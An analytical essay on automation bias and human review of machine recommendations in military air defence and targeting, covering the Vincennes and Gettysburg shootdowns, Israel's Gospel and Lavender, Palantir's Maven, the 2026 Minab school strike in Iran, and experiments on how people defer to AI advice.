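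The ship's recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily within its assigned airway and answering only on a civil IFF code, but the crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving at them. The IFF equipment received replies from a set distance, which an operator had to adjust by hand. The error probably started because the operator left it set to the airfield's distance after the airliner took off. The equipment picked up one brief military reply, most likely from another aircraft on the ground, and the operator reported an F-14.

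From then on, people mostly relied on one another. A petty officer repeatedly called out, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was losing height, though his own display would have shown it gaining height. The captain's air-defence adviser had the same reading available but passed on the report without checking it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told investigators. Navy medical officers suggested that under stress the petty officer's mind had rejected data that didn't fit the attack he expected.

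*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history, adds a more mechanical explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about the old number, the crew correctly reported what the jet was doing, not the airliner.

The crew acted on a belief about the aircraft that sound data on their own consoles contradicted. They were not exactly overruling the machine, because Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to do that. They had little time to check, since the captain had known about the aircraft for around four minutes and had less than one in which to decide. The ship's large shared screens could not show altitude as it changed.

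The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crowe thought it probably did not decide the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and kept coming would have looked dangerous at any height. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Events aboard the nearby frigate USS Sides give some support to Crist's view. Its captain saw the steady climb and the lack of any military radar signal, and concluded it was an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed the Aegis ship had better information.

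A blanket policy of trusting or distrusting the data would not have prevented both shootdowns. An order to trust the data might have saved Flight 655, but the Patriot crew trusted their data and killed two allied airmen. The Tornado shootdown is an imperfect example of automation bias, because the Patriot crew had so little other evidence. It would have helped more to give that crew a working link to headquarters, and to make someone on the Vincennes responsible for reading the altitude off the screen before the captain turned the firing key.

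### Friendly fire in the drone era

The US Navy repeated several of these failures on 22 December 2024. The aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts were under attack in the Red Sea from Houthi forces in Yemen, and had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg then mistook a returning F/A-18 for another cruise missile and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile from the Gettysburg passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

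According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF equipment was failing without the sailors on watch knowing. The data link that should have shown them friendly aircraft kept dropping out. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. The Navy later found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and has spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis. It still held the captain responsible, concluding that the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not justify the shot.

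A person could also have intervened after the first launch. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," and that word of possible friendly fire spread through the carrier group's staff. For almost five minutes, nobody gave an order to hold or cease fire.

More such losses followed in the war with Iran. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. On 4 December an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 after a series of Iranian drone and missile threats. These cases show that well-equipped forces under attack still find it hard to identify friendly aircraft. They are not evidence against automation, because the article does not indicate what part it played.

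Drones make engagement decisions harder. The long-range attack drones that Iran and Russia use cruise at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, about as fast as a light aircraft, so a rule that identifies missiles by their speed does not work on them. Small quadcopters can look like birds on radar, and many friendly drones carry no transponder. A swarm may also contain more targets than a crew can approve one at a time, which is the problem that led to Patriot's automatic mode.

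Counter-drone equipment in service automatically detects and follows drones and helps to aim a gun, jammer or interceptor at them. Some makers also advertise systems that can complete the whole engagement automatically. A brochure or test-range video can show that such a mode exists, but not whether a commander has switched it on near a busy airport or how often it picked the wrong object there. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that Poland and Romania were deploying Merops, an American system whose interceptor drones use AI to navigate when jamming cuts their links. Navigation is a much narrower function than deciding which aircraft to attack.

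### When the link drops

The same distinction applies to attack drones that finish their run without an operator. A small drone often loses its radio link in the last few hundred metres, because it has dropped behind a hill or come close to a jammer. Terminal guidance steers the drone over that last stretch without the link. While the video still works, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen. Software on the drone then finds the same patch of image in each new frame and steers towards it.

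The operator has made the engagement decision here, so the weapon can still count as semi-autonomous, as a homing missile can. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a bus pulls in front of the truck or the software switches to a similar vehicle.

Ukraine and Russia have both used drones with terminal guidance in combat. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised Ukrainian drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. That increase, if accurate, would explain why armies want the technology. But the success rate measures how often drones reach their targets and does not measure how often operators choose the right ones.

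A drone that searches an area and chooses a vehicle to attack also makes the engagement decision. Makers call these drones "autonomous", but they use the same word for drones that only complete an attack on a target a person chose. There is much less public evidence that drones have chosen their own targets in combat, and whether the Kargu-2 did so in Libya is disputed. A buyer can distinguish the two kinds by asking whether a person marked the particular object before the link dropped.

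### Over the sea and in a town

Air defence is the best argument for delegating engagement decisions to machines, because delegation works well there under certain conditions. Over open sea there are few objects in the air, and hardly anything except a missile flies just above the water towards a warship at several hundred metres a second. Speed and direction are therefore good evidence of an attack, and a sensor can measure both. The ship could be lost if its defences wait for human approval.

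These conditions can fail even at sea. In 1988, commercial air routes covered at least half of the Persian Gulf's navigable waters, and the U.S. Department of Defense counted at least 1,775 airline flights through the Oman control centre in one week, about 250 a day. Patriot's automatic mode had the same problem on land. Its logic came from a system designed for nuclear war at the edge of space, and the Army applied it to lower, crowded airspace where misidentification was far more likely.

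Almost every condition is worse in a town. People don't carry transponders, and neither their speed nor their heading shows whether they are fighters. A man running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing something behind him. Whether soldiers may lawfully attack a person can depend on what he is doing, and attacking him becomes unlawful as soon as he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

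The same error rate also produces a larger share of false alarms when real threats are rare. Software that recognises every real threat and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would flag a friendly aircraft about once in ten nights if ten missiles and ten friendly aircraft approached a ship each night. In a district with 20 fighters and 9,980 other people, it would flag all the fighters and about 100 others, so about five in six of the people flagged would not be fighters.

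Lack of time is also a weaker excuse when a force is choosing which building to strike or which person to follow, because it can usually wait for another look, whereas soldiers under fire in a street may have only seconds.

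## Software-generated target lists in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, military staffs who used software to choose buildings and people to attack could usually have waited to check a target again. But the software gave them many more targets to check, and their commanders wanted to strike quickly.

### From an old record to an approved target

A target nomination can start with new drone footage or a decades-old record. For fixed sites, the US military relies on a Defense Intelligence Agency database of thousands of possible enemy locations. Each location has a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). A US defence official told the paper that analysts may not notice or record changes to a site.

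Software merges these records with newer material, such as satellite pictures and intercepted communications, and flags or ranks candidate targets. Intelligence officers and legal advisers check each one. A commander, usually a three-star officer for American strikes, then approves it, and planners schedule it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that reviewers normally recheck the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something looks odd, they can ask for image-analysis software to compare satellite pictures for changes.

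Target vetting is a further check on whether the intelligence behind a nomination is accurate. US doctrine makes it optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

Extra reviewers add little if they all check a target against the same old database it was drawn from, because the two will match even if the site has changed. To catch outdated entries, someone has to bring in newer evidence, such as a recent photograph or a map of local schools. This becomes more important as records age. If 0.5% of military sites passed into civilian use each year (an invented rate), a list of 1,000 would contain about five such sites after one year and about 34 after seven.

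### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people. In November 2023, the Israeli army publicly described Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly, with a human analyst reviewing its recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that year that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. With the new software, it produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war and attacked about half of them.

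Most of the public evidence about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It based the scores on features that people shared with known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, such as belonging to the same WhatsApp group or often changing phones. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

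According to these officers, the army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

At that pace, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the people on the list were not militants. Confirming that each was a man would have caught any women among them, but none of the men listed by mistake, such as a policeman, a man who shared a militant's name and nickname, or one who had been given a militant's old phone. Abraham's sources said Lavender made all three of these errors.

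The officers also described deaths caused by information that was only hours old. A tracking program alerted them when a targeted man had entered his family home, so that the air force could bomb it. Sometimes the bomb fell hours later, when the man had left but his family was still inside.

The army replied that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The first part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, described software that started from known Hamas members and searched for people like them. The talk came eight months before the war, so it isn't evidence of how carefully officers checked the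 results during the fighting.

The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that senior Israeli officers disagreed about whether analysts had scrutinised the software's recommendations enough. The army told the paper that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The public still has only official statements and the accounts of a few anonymous officers, and would need the army's own records of review times and mistakes to test either.

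### The Maven Smart System

The American counterpart, Palantir's Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

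*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early strike to which Maven's image recognition contributed. During the 2019 raid in Syria in which the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died, the software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly but gave the commander no way of knowing who was inside.

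Shabibi argues that no evidence shows Maven has reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. Pentagon data published in 2024 partly support this view. Air Force Times reports that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts identified 84%. But these figures only measure how well Maven recognizes objects in images, and its other functions could still help staff avoid mistakes.

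The best-known claim for Maven, reported by CSET, is that a team of 20 in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war in 2003. The corps' first test of Maven, in August 2020, had not gone especially well. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every American combatant command had licences for it.

A hundredfold cut in staff measures effort, not accuracy. The larger staff of 2003 also gave more people a chance to notice a mistake. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of spotting a particular wrong target, the chance that at least one would spot it would be about 86% with 2,000 people and 2% with 20. This exaggerates the loss, because most of the 2,000 would never have looked at that target, and good software can show the 20 the relevant facts. But a commander who cuts the staff needs to know which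 of the lost jobs included checking.

Maven also uses language models, which process and write text, but accounts of their role differ. Albergotti reports that models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Washington Post reported that during planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied precise coordinates, and that pairing it with Claude sped up the campaign. The Decoder credits Claude itself with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day.

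These accounts are compatible if "Claude suggested" loosely describes a process in which Claude mostly summarised reports and other parts of Maven assembled the list. Anthropic, then in a legal dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of Claude, declined to comment to the Washington Post. Even a model that only summarises can affect whether a target is approved. If a 40-page file contains one line about a new school gate and the summary omits it, the officer reading the summary will probably never learn of the gate.

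### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 2,000 targets within the first week, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, described this as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

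The number of targets hit had reached 5,500 by 11 March. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that it had passed 13,000 by mid-April, and that staff had used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike packages. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary, puts the total at 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme that March.

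If one team had reviewed the first day's 1,000 targets one at a time over 24 hours, it would have had about 86 seconds for each. At the average pace of the first 12 days, it would have had about three minutes.

The 86-second figure is only an illustration, because no headquarters handles targets one at a time. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had 29 minutes per target. The work also started long before the first day. The Israeli army has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and the United States had been compiling its own list of Iranian targets for decades. Even a single team would have had half an hour for each of the 1,000 targets if it had started three weeks early and worked round the clock. The 86 seconds therefore describe the tempo of the campaign and shouldn't be compared with the 20-second review time that Israeli officers reported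 for Lavender.

Preparing targets years ahead helps only if someone checks them again before the strike. Three people familiar with the American process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Planners had also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and another source said the volume could have overwhelmed the analysts at Central Command.

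### The school in Minab

On the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that answers to Iran's supreme leader.

The school building had once been part of the base. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore for CNN, uses satellite images to show that the school and the base shared one compound in 2013. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. In December 2025 dozens of people were in the courtyard, apparently playing. The New York Times also found that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and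 the walls were now blue and pink. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

In 2019, one American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's account of a Los Angeles Times report. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who built the strike plan. At least one other intelligence database was not linked to it either. The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but no one updated its record.

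The Defense Intelligence Agency therefore sent Central Command data that labeled the building a military target, and officers there used that outdated information to create the coordinates. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against recent imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the American agency for satellite pictures and maps. As of March, investigators did not know why nobody had caught the error.

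In July, Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), also citing CNN's sources, adds that the target-development platform contained repeated alerts to verify the information again.

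In September, Bloomberg published the fullest account of what happened next. According to the summary in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The public accounts do not identify who then approved it or what that person saw. One source told the Washington Post that the approved record described the building as a factory.

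The missiles were Tomahawks, cruise missiles that the US Navy fires from ships. Torpey counts two hits on the school, while Just Security reports three impacts on the compound. After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved the children to an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

Reports of the death toll differ. Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, while an early American report carried by Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 civilians. State media later counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people, according to Cohen and colleagues. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168 as the total, with more than 100 of the dead under 12. Someone may have mistaken a total of 168 for the number of children, or the reverse. Torpey's September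 account gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports that researchers matched some names on lists of the dead to details on body bags and caskets, which is evidence of those individual deaths but cannot establish a total.

### An investigation without a published report

By 11 March, a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon then assigned a formal investigation to a general officer from outside Central Command. Lawmakers say that officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since.

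Cohen reports that the military also skipped a step it almost always takes after such a strike. It normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two were complete within a week and established that US forces had hit the school. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but commanders had not ordered this review by early July. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it, and that the report needed more time because the failures went back years. But one of CNN's sources said the review and the investigation could have gone ahead at the same time. Central Command also restricted access to the interviews with those involved, so officers still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

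In July, the Associated Press (2026) noted that more than 120 days had passed without a final accounting. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said the incident was still under investigation. The same week, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that US forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The administration has not accepted responsibility. President Donald Trump, who at first blamed Iran, said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

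### Old data, software and haste

Early reporting mostly blamed people. Officials told The New York Times in March that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and probably reflected a common human mistake. A similar error happened in 1999, when the CIA gave the military bad data based partly on old maps and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was spread thin. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

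Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the mistake at Minab. Former military officials said the base was probably a deliberate target, which people had put on a list long before the war, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Analysts missed changes in satellite pictures and failed to record public information about the school. Software could have found both by comparing the pictures or searching the internet.

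That is plausible, but the argument concerns software that nobody is known to have used on this target. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these had already caught some anomalies, so automation probably can help with stale records. But the additions also suggest that Maven had no adequate check of this kind on 28 February, when its users were already relying on its recommendations.

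The later evidence makes haste look more important. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven. Some expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. Target-list work that had once taken hours now took minutes, and the pace of the opening assault left less time for extra confirmation. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

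*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal analysis published by Opinio Juris, argues that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements, even if it did not create the faulty intelligence. Lawfare likewise warns that AI spreads the effects of bad data at unprecedented speed and scale, and that it adds some overconfidence.

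These arguments hold even if Maven made no error of its own. The old record explains why the nomination was wrong, and haste helps explain why reviewers missed it. Suppose 1% of nominations rest on stale records. A staff that reviews 100 nominations and catches 80% of the stale ones should expect an average of 0.2 wrong strikes. If faster software lets it review 1,000 nominations but shorter reviews catch only half the stale ones, it should expect five. Most of that increase comes from the number of nominations, so a force that speeds up its targeting must catch a larger share of errors just to keep the number of wrong strikes constant.

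It is unclear how much of the failure at Minab was due to automation bias. The officials' phrase "overreliance on AI" could cover several kinds of behaviour. A reviewer might have seen evidence of a school but trusted Maven's recommendation over it. Or nobody might have looked for such evidence, because everyone assumed that the software or another office had done so. The second possibility would resemble the Belgrade bombing, which did not involve AI. Researchers can distinguish these behaviours more clearly through experiments on reviewers than from a single strike. The commanders who reportedly overrode warnings about old data made a different error, because they ignored a computer system that was right.

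If CNN and Bloomberg are both correct, the military had one system that warned of old data, but some of its staff relied on another, wrongly believing it would warn them. A rule could have closed that gap by blocking any target nomination whose imagery was older than, say, six months until a named officer had looked at a new image. The rule would have delayed some strikes, but buildings don't move, so the military could still have struck them after the check.

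The Pentagon had also weakened its checks in ways unrelated to software. Torpey reports that its teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% over recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Nearly five months after the strike, according to ProPublica, the future of that work was still in doubt. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and nobody from any of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. If that one person had had to check all 1,000 of the first day's targets that day, they would have had an average of at most 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping.

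## How well people catch a machine's errors

Extra reviewers would have protected the school in Minab only if at least one of them had been likely to notice that the record was wrong. Human approval is a filter on the machine's proposals. With the number of nominations included, the earlier formula for the mistakes that pass through it becomes:

wrong actions approved = nominations × share wrong × probability that the reviewer accepts a wrong one

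The last term, written earlier as 1 − *c*, is the hardest to measure. A headquarters can count its nominations and audit a sample to estimate how many are wrong, but an error that reviewers miss tends to stay hidden until after the strike.

A reviewer's chance of catching a machine's error depends on why the machine erred as well as on how careful the reviewer is. An officer with a sharp photograph has a good chance of noticing that software has mislabelled a crane lorry as a launcher, but cannot tell that a record is outdated by checking it against the same record.

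Multiplying the software's error rate by the officer's does not give the error rate of the pair, because the same cases can mislead both. Both have trouble with blurred images and are misled by stale records. Suppose the software is wrong 5% of the time and an officer, tested alone, is wrong 10% of the time. The share of nominations that are both wrong and approved would be 0.5% only if the officer did as well on the software's mistakes as on everything else.

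### A thousand nominations

In the example below, 50 of 1,000 nominations (5%) are wrong, and the miss rates are invented. In the last row, 30 of the 50 errors come from a database that the reviewer also relies on, so the reviewer cannot detect them.

| Review | Errors the reviewer could detect | Share of those missed | Wrong nominations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with separate evidence | 50 | 10% | 5 |
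| Poor, with separate evidence | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Good, but sharing bad data | 20 | 10% | 32 |

The careful reviewer with bad data lets through slightly more errors than the careless one with good data. If two careful reviewers made their mistakes independently, adding the second would reduce the errors let through from 5 to 0.5 in the first row, but only from 32 to about 30 in the last. A recent photograph that exposed the 30 hidden errors in the last row would let the first reviewer reduce the 32 to 5 alone.

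Reviewers also reject correct proposals. If they rejected 10% of the 950 correct nominations, the force would lose 95 valid targets, and in air defence one such rejection could lead to the loss of the ship. In some jobs, human intervention mostly adds errors. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 catapult launches. The US Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick during the launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

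### The West Point experiment

The most direct measurement of these mistakes among future officers comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?* They invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to take a survey in May 2025, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same survey in 2022. All the civilians had attended university and were 25 or younger.

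Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. They gave their own answer first. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They also described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

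To measure automation bias, the researchers counted only advice attributed to AI in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a printed guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). When the researchers looked only at trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. They coded 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians' as algorithm aversion, meaning the participant rejected correct advice.

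The two pairs of automation bias rates measure the same behaviour but use different denominators. The lower pair divides by all the counted trials, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The higher pair divides only by the trials in which the advice was wrong, which were roughly half the total, so its rates are about twice as high. The higher pair is therefore the better guide to what happens when a machine errs. The cadets' true rate is still quite uncertain and could plausibly lie anywhere from 4.4% to 12.1%.

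The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as switching to match it, but a participant who was already right could not switch when the advice was also correct. The trial counts suggest that the study recorded many of these cases as rejections. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so with five easier rounds per participant, there should have been about 1,560 AI trials for the civilians and 524 for the cadets. The results include 1,592 and 516, so the researchers seem to have counted every AI trial, whether or not the advice contradicted the participant. If half of those trials contained correct advice, the cadets "rejected" it around 89% of the time. They had got 77% of the practice rounds right unaided, so much of this apparent aversion was probably agreement with the advice.

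The 8.3% figure understates how often a cadet would let a machine's error through, because a reviewer can also make the same mistake before hearing any advice. If cadets began with the wrong answer in 23% of these trials, as they did in practice, wrong advice would have ended in a wrong final answer about 31% of the time, with roughly 23 points coming from their own misidentifications and 8 from deferring to the machine. At that rate, they would approve about 16 of 50 wrong nominations, rather than the roughly four implied by 8.3%.

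### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including lessons on AI, made the cadets better judges of when to trust AI. They acknowledge that their design cannot prove this. The training was not randomly assigned, and neither AI background nor trust in AI had a detectable effect in the adjusted comparison.

Differences in skill at the task may explain part of the gap. The civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, even from a source of unknown quality. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds with two possible answers each are a crude test of ability.

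The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether it was a person or an algorithm made little difference. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible when an army's test reports are honest. It could not help the cadets in this experiment because the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other.

There are other reasons not to apply 8.3% to a targeting cell. The participants were students who volunteered for a small amount of course credit and typically finished in 12 minutes. The civilian survey took place three years earlier, mostly before the public had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. The advice was right only about half the time, whereas an army would field a tool only if it did much better. The experiment also did not test missed alarms, in which the machine stays silent and the person must notice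 the danger. The paper also cites the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, which is doubtful because Aegis did not identify types of aircraft.

### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which covered about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The main measure was how often people changed their answer after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding.

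If that is right, a short introductory course could make officers defer to software more than they otherwise would. But the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. Few participants were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions on AI correctly. The advice was also often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The estimate of 16% for the most knowledgeable group could reflect good judgement or stubbornness.

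In the study, people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds and less often if they had done well in practice. A reviewer who is good at identifying aircraft unaided is therefore less likely to defer to a machine, whether the machine is right or wrong.

### Do accurate machines make worse reviewers?

People have little reason to check a machine that is nearly always right. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed earlier experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. They found that people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. They also found the bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was difficult to verify. They caution that few of the studies tested whether the effect was significant against a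 control group.

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, draws on the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues to argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. On this view, systems that fail more often are typically safer because people watch them more closely. By the formula, if a new version of the software cuts the share of wrong nominations from 5% to 1%, more errors get through only if reviewers become more than five times as likely to accept a wrong one. That is impossible if they were already missing over a fifth of the errors. If they had been missing 10%, they would now have to miss more than half.

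So a better machine will often reduce the number of mistakes even while it makes its supervisors less careful. Pfaff's warning applies more strongly if commanders respond by having the same staff review more nominations, or by using the machine in places where nobody has tested it. Supervisors are also less likely to catch the errors that remain, which matters greatly if one wrong strike could start a war.

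In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether showing people a machine's reasoning would help them catch its errors. They asked 193 people, mostly students, to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice that was correct either 65% or 90% of the time. Some participants saw only the scores behind each recommendation, while others also saw how the software had calculated them. Those who saw the calculations were faster and more accurate overall, and they did not reject more good advice when the software was less reliable, as the others did. Seeing the calculations did not reduce how often people accepted bad advice from the more reliable software, perhaps because people stop reading explanations once they trust the machine.

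The evidence is mixed on whether higher reliability itself causes people to miss more errors. Gegoff and colleagues describe two earlier experiments. In one, participants accepted more advice without checking, and more wrong advice, when a drone-swarm aid was right 90% of the time than when it was right 70% of the time. In the other, which used a simulated robot squad member, higher reliability affected only participants' trust in the robot.

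### People and machines deciding together

Experiments outside the armed forces suggest that the cadets' low rate would not hold for every task. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants who used prescribing software acted on its incorrect alerts between 52% and 66% of the time across conditions. They also missed dangerous prescriptions more often when the software failed to flag them than when they had no software. But correct alerts greatly reduced errors, so a hospital that removed the software to eliminate automation bias would probably harm more patients.

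Missed alerts matter in military systems because reviewers see only what the software puts in their queue. If it fails to flag an ambulance near a target, the officer sees a file with no warning. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes the same danger in nuclear regulation, where a reviewer may treat the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Doctors reading heart traces did better than the prescribers. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians still accepted a quarter of the machine's incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It is unwise to apply a catch rate from one job to another, because the reviewer's evidence, time and familiarity with the task differ, as does the kind of mistake the machine makes.

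*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to a decision to use force. Participants in a simulation had to tell enemy fighters from civilians and then heard a robot's opinion. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identifications, even though its disagreement was random. The robot's physical presence made no difference compared with seeing it on a screen, and a more human-like appearance raised trust only modestly. The visual information was uncertain, so participants may have had little confidence in their own answers, as would many soldiers looking at grainy video.

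A machine's general reputation may matter less when its quality changes from case to case. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports shape-sorting experiments in which randomly mixing aids of different reliability weakened the effect of reliability on performance and made the accuracy of each cue matter more. Sorting shapes is very different from choosing targets, but the result suggests that people can pay attention to each case if the task gives them a reason to.

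### Waiting for a rare mistake

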